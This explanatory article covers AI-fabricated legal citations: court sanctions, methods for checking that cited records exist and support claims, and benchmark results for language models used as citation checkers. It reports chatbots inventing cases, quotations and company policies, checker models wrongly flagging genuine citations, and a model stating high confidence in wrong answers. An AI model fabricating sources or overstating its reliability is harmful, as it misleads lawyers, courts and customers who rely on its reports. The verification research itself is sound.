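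These rules mostly spell out an existing duty. Lawyers in federal court already certify under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, which at least means reading the cases they cite. Explicit wording may help people without a lawyer, who often don't know that AI tools invent cases. The Texas wording is useful because it mentions holdings and so clearly covers citing a real case for something the court never decided.

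### Do sanctions deter?

Known cases have kept rising since *Mata*, despite wide publicity and heavier penalties. Some judges have concluded that lighter penalties don't work. In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted in Liu and colleagues).

But a rising count doesn't show that sanctions have no effect. The number of known cases is roughly

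$$D = F \times e \times d,$$

where $F$ is the number of AI-assisted filings, $e$ the share that contain unchecked false citations and $d$ the share of those that courts detect and report. Sanctions are meant to reduce $e$. If they cut it in half while AI-assisted filings increased sixfold, the number of known cases would still triple. Judges also see only the people whom earlier penalties failed to deter, since a lawyer who read about *Mata* and checked her citations never appears in the database.

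Individual cases show some limits of deterrence. Feldman continued after a direct warning from the judge. In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The Straits Times reports that the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. He trusted the tool to fix errors he knew about, so a larger fine might have helped less than a requirement to open each case.

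Penalties may have more effect on what lawyers do after someone finds an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The court in *Lnu* made a similar comment. Such leniency rewards lawyers who admit errors quickly, which saves the court time, but it does little to prevent the first false filing.

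Courts could measure deterrence directly by checking every citation in a random sample of each year's filings, including unchallenged ones. Comparing states that adopt a verification rule with similar states that don't would then show whether the rule reduces the share of false citations or only changes how many people get caught.

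## Checking that a cited record exists

Anyone auditing a court's filings or checking a single brief before filing it has to look up every citation. The checker extracts each citation, looks up its reference, compares the record found with the citation, searches by name if the lookup fails, and marks the result in one of four ways. A citation is *found* if a record exists with the same reference, name, court and date, and *mismatched* if the reference belongs to a different record. It is *absent* if a source that would list a genuine record has none with that reference. If no record turns up but the source could easily lack a genuine one, the citation is *undecided* and the checker needs a better source.

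### Looking up a reference

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of them covers the first two steps by finding the case citations in a text and looking them up. It accepts about 50 pages and looks up as many as 250 citations at a time, with a limit of 60 citations a minute (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*). The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations on 193 pages, so checking it would take about 17 minutes and several requests.

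The tool does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as *id.*, which means "the same source as before". A checker therefore has to search the text for citations the tool skipped. The tool returns a code for each citation it finds.

| Code | Meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | The reference matches a record | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Compare name, court and date |
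| 300 | The reference matches several records | 1 H. 150, which fits a case in Handy's Ohio Reports and another in the Hawaii Reports | Choose between them by name |
| 404 | The form is valid, but the database has no such record | 1 U.S. 200 | Search by name |
| 400 | The database does not recognize the reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | Look for a typing error, then search by name |

Citations after the 250th get the code 429, which means the tool has not looked them up yet. A program that treats every code except 200 as a sign of fabrication would flag them all.

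In one brief from their benchmark, Liu and colleagues replaced "133 S. Ct. 1017" with "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". No reporter is called "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so the lookup should fail with code 400, and the checker can mark the reference absent. A search by case name should still find the real case and its correct reference, because the researchers changed only the reference. For an invented case such as *Varghese*, the name search would find nothing either.

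The second example is "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338". This lookup succeeds because *Cinel v. Connick* begins on that page. The code 200 means only that the reference exists, so the checker has to compare the names to notice the mismatch. The writer may have misnamed *Cinel* or given the wrong page for *Boone*, and searching for *Boone v. Vinson* helps to settle which. If no case has that name, the citation may be invented, with a page number taken from a real case, as *Varghese* was.

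Names seldom match exactly. CourtListener lists "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89" where one brief has "FOP Lodge No. 89". Briefs from before language models were widely used contain "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and "587 U.S. 460" where the writer meant volume 567. An exact comparison would flag all of these, but a loose one could accept the wrong case when the name is common. The court, date and docket number help tell cases with the same name apart, as they did for *Brown v. Colvin* in the Arizona brief.

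### When the lookup fails

Sometimes a lookup fails only because the citation is in a short form. One brief cites *Mohawk* as "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". In the study by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and got code 404, because 608 is a page inside the decision. The agent then looked up page 599, where the decision begins, and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*.

A different source can also confirm a citation. Another brief cites *Walters v. Benedict College* with the Westlaw number 2006 WL 644442, which a CourtListener search did not find. The agent then found a document on the web from a 2014 federal case that cites *Walters* with the same docket and Westlaw numbers. This is good evidence, because a document of that age is very unlikely to contain a chatbot's invention. A brief or blog post from 2026 would be weaker evidence, since it might repeat the same fabrication.

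Checkers should also record the database they searched and the date. When the lookup tool launched in April 2024, its database had nearly ten million citations (Lissner, 2024, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*). It now has about 18.1 million, so a search that failed in 2024 may succeed today.

### Testing language models as checkers

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, LePhantomCite, measures how well language models find bad citations. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used language models. The other 300 are the holdings discussed earlier, which older models wrote.

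The researchers planted errors in half of the 1,000 excerpts, using all five kinds in their taxonomy. For non-existent citations, they combined invented reporters with random volume and page numbers. For name mismatches, they substituted the name or reference of another real case. They changed pincites to earlier pages of the same opinion. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to replace one or two words in quotations with synonyms and to rewrite holdings to make them false. They repeated each invented reference or swapped name throughout the brief so that a checker could not find the error by comparing it with a correct copy. Across the whole benchmark, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contain an error.

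The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model first worked from the excerpt alone, then as an agent that could take up to 30 steps. The agent could look up citations, search CourtListener and the web, and read opinions. After each step, it updated a written list of which citations, quotations and holdings were correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

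Recall is the share of errors that a model found. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to a real error.

| Model | Recall without search | Recall with search | Precision without search | Precision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
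| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. A lawyer checking her own brief might prefer GPT-5, since she can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes on Westlaw. A court clerk screening other people's filings might prefer Claude Code, because a wrong flag could lead to a false accusation.

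Searching increased every model's recall but reduced precision for three of the five. One likely reason is that some models treat a failed lookup as proof of fabrication, so more lookups give them more chances to be wrong.

These figures cover all five kinds of error, but an existence check can expose only two of them, non-existent citations and name mismatches. The GPT-5 and Gemini agents found every planted error of both kinds. Claude Code found 93.5% of the non-existent citations and 83.8% of the name mismatches, and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, found 58.1% and 49.1%.

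The perfect scores come from a fairly easy test. The invented reporters made the non-existent citations easy to spot, whereas *Varghese* had a real reporter and *Brown v. Colvin* had a believable Westlaw number. The researchers also only altered citations that CourtListener had, so the benchmark probably has few, if any, invented Westlaw numbers. The sample is also small. Based on the published percentages, only about 31 of the test citations were non-existent, and a checker that finds all 31 could still miss up to about 10% of such citations in the long run.

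GPT-5 missed no citations of these two kinds, so its misses were all wrong pincites, misquotations or misrepresented holdings. In 36.7% of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent used all 30 steps before it had checked the citation. In 39.7% of the excerpts, it wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup. Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked everything, overlooking part of a citation or giving its answer in the wrong format. An ordinary program could extract the citations and look up each one once, leaving the model more steps for reading opinions.

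Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers. The agent found more than ten in the original briefs, including "Gieg v. DRR" for *Gieg v. DDR*. Liu and colleagues corrected the benchmark's labels.

### Why absence from a database is weak evidence

CourtListener lacked about 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected (2,854 of 27,949). Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Of the 132 genuine citations of this type in the test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%.

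GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it kept searching. It confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, since CourtListener may have a decision without its Westlaw number. This avoids false alarms, but a real case cited with the wrong Westlaw number could pass.

How much a failed lookup proves depends on the type of reference. Let $c$ be the share of genuine references of one type that the database contains, and suppose that no invented reference matches a record by accident. A failed lookup then multiplies the odds of fabrication by

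$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

If the database contains 99.9% of the decisions in a printed reporter, a failed lookup makes the odds of fabrication 1,000 times higher. If it contains hardly any Westlaw numbers, a failed lookup for one barely changes the odds. For an unpublished order, the docket number is usually more useful, because the checker can look it up in the court's own records.

If court records were easier to search, failing to find a case would be stronger evidence that it doesn't exist. PACER, the official system for US federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial services can cost up to $100 per query. Canada has CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, Liu and colleagues note that CanLII does not allow AI agents to search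 it, so a person has to do the lookup.

Commercial checkers have the same problem when they rely on an incomplete database. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of a tool that uses CourtListener. The reviewer added a couple of fake citations to an appellate brief he had filed. The tool flagged them as invalid, but it also flagged a number of citations he knew to be valid.

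### Lessons from academic references

Researchers who check academic references have made the same mistake on a larger scale. In the first version of a study of 50 survey papers on language models, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations were "phantoms" because he could not match them to a record. When he repeated the audit, he found that none of those 939 citations was fabricated (İlter, 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*). Some lookups had failed because his program copied extra text onto the end of valid identifiers.

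The second audit took the references from the papers' source files and never counted a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations. The first audit had therefore flagged hundreds of genuine references as fabricated and missed most of the fabricated ones. This is a good reason to check the extraction step by hand, at least on a sample.

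Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of these had the real work's identifier, so looking it up would have succeeded. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Legal citations should also have every detail compared with the record, even when the lookup succeeds.

Language models can also flag real references as fake. The Decoder reported that in tests of CiteAudit, a free citation-checking tool, GPT-5.2 detected many forged academic citations but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

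Two other studies handle unmatched references more carefully. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education research, treats them only as possible hallucinations. If one person finds no credible record, a second searches databases, publishers' pages and the web. The researchers call a reference hallucinated only if these searches fail and it contains verifiably false details.

Checking references individually is too slow when there are millions, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the total number of hallucinated references instead. Until late 2022, the share of references that its program could not match was fairly stable, and formatting faults and gaps in the databases explained the failures. The share rose sharply in 2023, and the researchers count only the increase above the earlier level as hallucinated. This gives a reasonable estimate for a whole field if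 the program's ordinary failure rate stays the same, but it cannot show whether a particular reference is fake, which a judge or editor needs to know.

### What a flag means in a batch of 1,000 citations

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 citations, of which 66 are fabricated, about the rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. Assume that the database lacks 100 of the genuine citations, in line with the 10% gap in CourtListener, and that the checker catches 80% of the fabrications. Assume also that it never flags a genuine citation that the database contains. If $F$ is the number of fabrications, $r$ the share caught, $M$ the number of genuine citations missing from the database and $a$ the share of those that the checker wrongly flags, then

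$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{Fr}{Fr + Ma}.$$

The checker catches $66 \times 0.8 = 52.8$ fabrications on average. At GPT-5's false-flag rate of 25.0%, it also flags 25 genuine citations, so about 68% of its flags are right. At Gemini's rate of 65.9%, it flags about 66 genuine citations, and only about 45% of its flags are right. At either rate, it misses about 13 fabrications.

Flags are less reliable when fewer citations are fabricated. If 12 of the 1,000 citations were fabricated, close to the rate for the best GPT-4o release, about 28% of the flags would be right at the lower false-flag rate and 13% at the higher. A court that screens mostly honest filings should therefore expect most flags to be false alarms, even from a checker that performed well on a benchmark where a quarter of the citations were bad.

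A safer design sends citations that fail the lookup or the name comparison to a person instead of asking the model for a verdict. If all 66 fabrications fail one of those checks, the person has to check 166 citations in Westlaw instead of 1,000: the 66 fabrications and the 100 genuine citations missing from the free database. About 40% of the citations they check would be fabricated. The Westlaw check also avoids accusing a lawyer of fabrication just because the free database lacks a case.

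### Applying the procedure to company policies

A company can check the policies its chatbot cites against a register of its own rules. Chatbots often state a rule without naming a policy, so the checker has to extract every sentence that tells a customer what the company allows, requires or charges. The checker has to compare the version and date as well as the title, because a policy usually keeps its name when its content changes.

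Each entry in the register should contain the policy's number, title, version and full text, and the dates that version took effect and ended. Suppose a register lists refund policy R-12, with version 3 in force from 1 March to 30 June 2026 and version 4 from 1 July. A customer who bought a product on 20 June asks for a refund on 5 July. The company applies the rules in force on the day of purchase, so it should use version 3.

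| What the chatbot cites | What the register contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-12, version 3 | This version was in force on 20 June | Found |
| R-12, version 4 | This version took effect after the purchase | Mismatched |
| R-12, version 5 | The complete list of versions ends at 4 | Absent |
| A "holiday returns rule" | No such title, but the register does not yet cover seasonal offers | Undecided |

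A checker that compared only the title, or used the date of the conversation, would wrongly accept version 4, because it is a real policy and is in force on the day the customer asks.

If a register is complete, a policy's absence from it is strong evidence that the policy doesn't exist. Cursor's invented login policy would have failed such a check immediately. But companies also have rules that nobody has written down in the right place, like the 96-hour wait at T-Tech. When the check can't settle whether a policy exists, the chatbot should pass the question to the department responsible for the rule, much as the court's clerk settled whether *Varghese* was real.

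The register must also keep versions no longer in force, or a lookup can't distinguish a repealed policy from an invented one. Ovcharov had this difficulty with one cited article of a Ukrainian code, even though the legislation register he used had 249 current entries and 36,769 historical ones for that code. The article appeared in neither group, and its neighbours, articles 262 and 264, were missing too.

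A gap in the record of replacements can mislead a language model that checks whether a policy is still in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this with four models. When the record was correct, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When some replacements were removed, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the documents' texts, even if the record indicated only that no replacement was listed. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete brought three of the four models most of the way back to their performance with the texts alone, both in the outdated citations they caught and in the false alarms they raised.

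In a policy register, an ordinary program should compare the dates wherever the record is complete, since a model adds nothing to that step. The register should label any gaps, and a blank "replaced by" field should not count as evidence that a policy is current.

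## Checking that a record supports the claim

Once a lookup has found the cited record, the checker still has to compare it with what the text claims. To do this, the checker splits the text into single claims, finds the passage that each claim relies on, compares any quotation with the record word for word, and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

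### Splitting up the *Blackwell* citation

The brief that misused *Blackwell v. Eskin* asked a court to dismiss a defamation suit. On page 8, it claimed that a Pennsylvania appeals court in *Blackwell* had required plaintiffs to show the "precise defamatory content and origin" of a statement, even an embarrassing or upsetting one. It then cited pages 1128–29 of the opinion, which begins at 916 A.2d 1123, for a quotation saying that it is not enough to allege harm "without identifying the defamatory words and the speaker".

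The case and its reference are real, so the citation passes the existence check. The passage contains at least five claims.

| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Pennsylvania appeals court decided *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123 | Look up the reference | True |
| The court required plaintiffs to identify the defamatory words | Read the opinion | Not addressed |
| The court required plaintiffs to identify the speaker | Read the opinion | Not addressed |
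| This applies even to embarrassing or upsetting statements | Read the opinion | Not addressed |
| The quoted sentence is on pages 1128–29 | Search the text | Fabricated |

The "not addressed" results rely on Liu and colleagues' account of the opinion. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), Judge William Stickman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania listed the quotation among several nonexistent ones that the defendant's lawyer, Tyrone Blackburn, had submitted.

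In the real *Blackwell* case, an assistant basketball coach sued a television reporter over a statement in a broadcast. According to Sports Litigation Alert, the court ruled for the reporter because nothing suggested that he knew or suspected the statement was false, and because the coach had not shown that he lost a job over it. The court was reviewing a summary judgment, a ruling made after both sides have gathered evidence. Blackburn needed a rule about what a complaint must contain, which courts decide at an earlier stage. MediaLawLetter (2006) listed the case under the heading "Court Affirms Dismissal", so a checker who read only the heading could easily miss this difference.

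Blackburn's brief cited *Blackwell* again for a rule about civil conspiracy, with another fabricated quotation. But the coach in that case had sued for defamation, false light (a misleading portrayal) and interference with future contracts. A checker has to check every citation of a case, because a record that supports one claim may be irrelevant to the next.

Stickman also found invented quotations attributed to his own earlier opinion. After the other side pointed out the problems, Blackburn filed a reply with more quotations that were partly fabricated. Stickman struck both briefs from the record. ChurchLeaders' *TD Jakes Defamation Lawsuit Update* reports that he ordered Blackburn to pay more than $76,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

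### Comparing quotations

An ordinary program can compare quotations with the record. It should ignore line breaks and page numbers, allow for changes marked by square brackets, and split the quotation at each ellipsis. Every fragment then has to appear in the record in the same order.

Exact comparison catches changes that a reader would miss. A quotation in one original brief said that a dispute "specifically falls within those carve-outs", and Liu and colleagues changed this to "specifically resides within those exclusions". A language model that compares meanings may accept the new wording, but a text search won't find it in the source. Judging meaning is harder. The GPT-5 agent in their benchmark found 95.2% of the misquotations but only 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings.

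A quotation can also match the record exactly and still mislead, as when a court's opinion repeats what one party said. The checker should read the surrounding sentences to see whose position is being quoted.

### Finer labels for support

A long brief may contain hundreds of claims of unequal importance. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose checking a claim if the user would plausibly act differently depending on whether it is true. These include claims about deadlines, rights and the choice of court.

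In one example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is therefore wrong, even though the cited rule does set a 30-day limit. A checker who confirms only what the cited rule says will approve an answer that could make the person give up on day 40, when they can still appeal.

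Taranukhin and Shwartz use seven labels for the relation between a claim and its source. The examples in the table draw on their work and on cases described earlier.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim, and its conditions are met | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), cited for a 60-day limit in the case above |
| Inferential | The claim follows through a legal step, such as a definition | An opinion gives a statute's section number, and the claim names the crime in that section |
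| Partial | The source supports only a narrower claim | A rule for ordinary civil appeals, cited for "your appeal is due in 30 days" |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding |
| No address | The source is on the topic but silent on the claim | *Blackwell*, cited for how to plead defamation |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of its court, date or status | A tax court decision, cited for a bankruptcy deadline |
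| Unsettled | Authorities conflict, or none is controlling | A question on which appeals courts disagree |

The extra labels help a writer decide whether to narrow a claim that the source only partly supports or find a different source for one it doesn't address. Taranukhin and Shwartz have tried the labels on only 18 answers, which they wrote themselves, so their results don't show how often real systems make each error.

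### A benchmark of 3,396 claims

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests how well language models perform the last step when they have the full opinion. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses explanatory parentheticals, the brief notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the threat was a bail-qualifying offense)". Each makes a short claim about one decision.

The researchers collected 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract over 700 parentheticals. After removing direct quotations and simple factual summaries, they had 180 examples of the style they wanted. They then had a model write 849 supported claims about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025.

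The model then wrote false versions of the supported claims, with the full decision as input so that the vocabulary and topic would still fit. Refuted claims conflict with the decision, while not-found claims add something that the decision neither confirms nor denies. The benchmark contains 849 supported, 1,698 refuted and 849 not-found claims.

The table shows how often seven models gave the correct label for each type of distortion, averaged from their individual scores. (The paper's own averages are up to two percentage points lower in some rows.)

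| Distortion | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Reversing the outcome | Refuted | 96% |
| Swapping a name for another in the same opinion | Refuted | 91% |
| Attributing the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 87% |
| Adding a plausible procedural detail | Not found | 83% |
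| Saying the court declined to address an argument that it never discussed | Not found | 82% |
| Adding a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | Not found | 74% |

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B caught only 24% of the added precedents. This one model accounts for much of the low average in the last row, which rises to about 83% without it.

The most dangerous mistake is to call an unsupported claim supported. Demir and Canbaz measure it with the false entailment rate,

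$$\text{FER} = P(\text{model answers "supported"} \mid \text{the claim is refuted or not found}).$$

The next table gives this rate separately for the two types of false claim.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Refuted claims called supported | Not-found claims called supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
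| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Most models noticed contradictions more reliably than missing support. A model can detect a contradiction by comparing the claim with one sentence, but to find that support is missing, it has to rule out every sentence in the opinion. The false claims about *Blackwell* are harder to catch because they lack support rather than contradict the opinion. The same is true of an invented reason for a business decision when the minutes record what the company decided but not why.

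Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, but it had extracted the sample parentheticals and apparently also written the claims, which may have made them easier for it to classify. Each claim's label comes from the instructions for generating it, and Demir and Canbaz do not describe a human check of the whole set.

They read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. In one of these, the decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, while the claim describes the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. That description of the section is correct but does not appear in the decision. The benchmark therefore labels the claim "not found", but most models labeled it "supported".

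The researchers treat this as a failure because the models used their legal knowledge instead of the text. Taranukhin and Shwartz would probably call it inferential support, and a lawyer who opened the statute would accept the claim. But relying on legal knowledge is harmful when that knowledge is wrong or when the court took an unusual view. A checker could handle both cases by asking the model to name every source its verdict depends on, including the statute.

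### When none of the holdings is right

PARCEL gives the model the cited opinion. *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir's CaseHOLD test, gives it only the citing passage, and the model has to choose a holding. Of the 5,314 items, 3,644 had a correct holding, and the other 1,670 were altered items where the right answer was "none of these".

Jev, the cautious decision model, chose a holding in 30% of the altered items, while the text-generating models did so in at least 38%. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the unaltered items. Three other decision models also return probabilities but chose a holding in 41% to 61% of the altered items, so returning probabilities does not in itself make a model cautious.

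The probabilities let a user choose how cautious the system is. A court clerk could require "none of these" to reach 60% before the system abstains, while a lawyer preparing an appeal could set the limit at 20%. A text-generating model gives one answer and has no such setting. In a pilot test, Demir asked one of these models, GPT-6 Luna, to state its confidence. Its stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding even though none was right.

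### Three ways to combine two models

Demir tested three rules for pairing a text-generating model with a decision model.

- **Veto:** the system accepts the text model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none of these" is above a set limit.
- **Agreement gate:** the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends everything else to a person.
- **Decision model first:** the decision model answers if it is confident enough, and the system asks the text model only about the remaining items. This mainly saves money.

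Demir set the limits on 30% of the items and measured the results on the other 70%. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of all items. Adding an agreement gate with Perplexity's pplx-decider reduced this to 9.4%, at about 1% extra cost. Needless reviews, in which a person receives an item although the right holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The 12.7% understates that person's work. Almost a third of the items had no right holding, and the system correctly flagged most of them. Those flags add at least another 22% of all items, and a lawyer would have to look for a better authority for each one. This extra work would be smaller in ordinary use, where the right holding is missing less often.

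### How costly must a wrong citation be?

A wrong citation can lead to a sanction, while a needless review costs a lawyer a few minutes. Accuracy counts both as one error, which is the grading problem that also rewards guessing. Demir instead scores a system by

$$\text{cost} = kW + R,$$

where $W$ is the number of wrong citations, $R$ the number of needless reviews, and $k$ the cost of a wrong citation measured in needless reviews. He knows of no study that estimates $k$ for legal research. But his published percentages can be turned into counts, which show how large $k$ must be before Jev becomes preferable to another model.

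| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was listed | All wrong citations ($W$) | Needless reviews ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 503 | 461 | 964 | 955 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 631 | 364 | 995 | 153 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1,029 | 799 | 1,828 | 255 |

For Gemini, 37.8% of 1,670 is 631, and 4.2% of 3,644 is 153. Its accuracy of 78.4% means about 4,166 of 5,314 answers were correct. Subtracting those and the 153 from 5,314 leaves 995 wrong citations.

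Jev has the lower cost if the wrong citations it avoids outweigh its extra reviews. Compared with Gemini, this requires

$$k > \frac{955 - 153}{995 - 964} = \frac{802}{31} \approx 26.$$

If a needless review takes ten minutes, a wrong citation would have to cause more than four hours of work for Jev to be the better choice. If we count only the items with no right holding, a wrong citation would have to cause only $802/(631-503)$, or about 6, times as much work as a needless review. This favours Jev too much because it ignores the items where the right holding was listed. Jev chose a wrong holding in 461 of those items and Gemini in 364, which cancels most of Jev's advantage.

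The figure of 26 could also be anywhere from about 20 to 36 because of rounding in the published percentages alone. A difference of 31 wrong citations among 5,314 items could easily be due to chance, and if the true difference is zero, no value of $k$ makes Jev preferable to Gemini.

The comparison with GLM 5.3 Flash, whose price is closest to Jev's, is much clearer. Jev is preferable if $k$ is above $700/864$, or about 0.8, which includes cases where a wrong citation is slightly less harmful than a needless review.

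A user who can afford Gemini can do better with the agreement gate than with either model alone. The gate beats Gemini once $k$ exceeds $(12.7-3.0)/(18.4-9.4)$, or about 1.1, and it produces fewer wrong citations and fewer needless reviews than Jev, whose rates are both about 18% of items. The gate is therefore the sensible starting point for a lawyer facing a possible fine. At $k = 10$, the best rule for most of the pairs Demir tested is stricter. It sends more than half of the items to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

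These values depend on the mix of questions. If more of them had a right answer, Jev would have fewer chances to prevent a wrong citation and more chances to cause a needless review. A firm should recalculate $k$ with its own documents before choosing a model.

### Long opinions, overruled cases and disputed readings

Neither benchmark shows how accuracy changes with the length of an opinion. PARCEL accepted decisions of 2,000 characters, about a page, and gave the models the whole text. *Commit or Abstain?* used short excerpts and did not show the models the cited opinion. A tool working on a 100-page opinion will often search it and read only a few passages. If none of them supports the claim, the opinion may not address the point, or the search may have missed the relevant page. The tool should report "no support in the passages searched" until it has read the full text.

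Overruling an opinion doesn't change its text, so a checker given only the opinion can correctly find that it supports a claim that a court would no longer accept as law. The checker also has to consult a service that tracks later decisions, because the record itself doesn't show that the opinion was overruled. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend testing for this problem by keeping the source the same and changing the date or the court in the question. A good checker should then change its verdict.

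Some claims have no single correct label. Stickman wrote that lawyers may make creative comparisons and even stretch existing case law, but may not cite a case for something it does not discuss. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept an argument that a court may reject, as long as the writer presents it as an argument, states the current law accurately and discloses opposing authority. Some graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues disagreed about whether a source supported an answer. When a reading is disputed, software is more useful if it shows the lawyer the relevant passage beside the claim instead of giving only a verdict.

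### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models because there were few claims that every model got wrong. But all seven models got the same eight claims wrong, when the expected number would have been about 0.00004 if their errors had been independent. At least four models were wrong on each of 158 claims, so a strict majority vote would have been right on about 95% of claims, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash alone.

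The agreement gate has the same weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding on about 18% of items and pplx-decider on about 26%. They gave the same wrong holding on 9.4% of items. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 5%, and not always with the same holding. Some items are harder for every model, and the two may also have learned similar things in training. When Demir showed models only a case's citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and pplx-decider 71.2%, compared with 20% by chance. Both have clearly memorized a lot of case law, so they could also have memorized the same errors.

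Training one model on another's answers can pass on errors directly. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, which a law firm can run on its own computers, to reproduce Jev's probabilities. The trained copy chose a wrong holding and abstained needlessly about as often as Jev did. It is useful for a firm that cannot send client documents to an outside service, but it would be a poor check on Jev's answers.

An automated report can also give a lawyer false confidence. When the other side exposed Blackburn's quotations as false, he replied that a LexisNexis document analysis had found a pattern of misquotation in its own brief. Stickman read that brief and found no fabricated quotations or misrepresented cases.

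Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that an expert confirm a model's verdict on every high-risk claim. This has to include claims the model marked as supported, because a lawyer who reads only the flagged citations will miss any that both the writing model and the checking model got wrong.

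## Detecting fabrication from the model's own signals

A checker cannot always look up the record, because a court may have sealed it or a company may keep no register of its old policies. Even when the records are searchable, someone with 1,000 citations and one afternoon must decide which to check first. The model's own signals can help. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time it is asked, and its activations often differ between true and invented details. Any chatbot user can repeat a question, but reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

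### Comparing repeated answers

The simplest signal is how a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a model completing "Lionel Messi is a". The model probably gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training data included many texts about him. After "John Smith is a", it has little information to use and spreads its probability over many professions. If the software picks words with some randomness, repeated completions will nearly always call Messi a footballer but will give John Smith different professions.

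SelfCheckGPT uses this to score each sentence of an answer. It first generates the answer to be checked, then generates $N$ more answers to the same prompt with the randomness turned up. For each sentence, it asks a language model whether each extra answer supports that sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If $x_i^n$ is the result of comparing sentence $i$ with extra answer $n$, the sentence's score is

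$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

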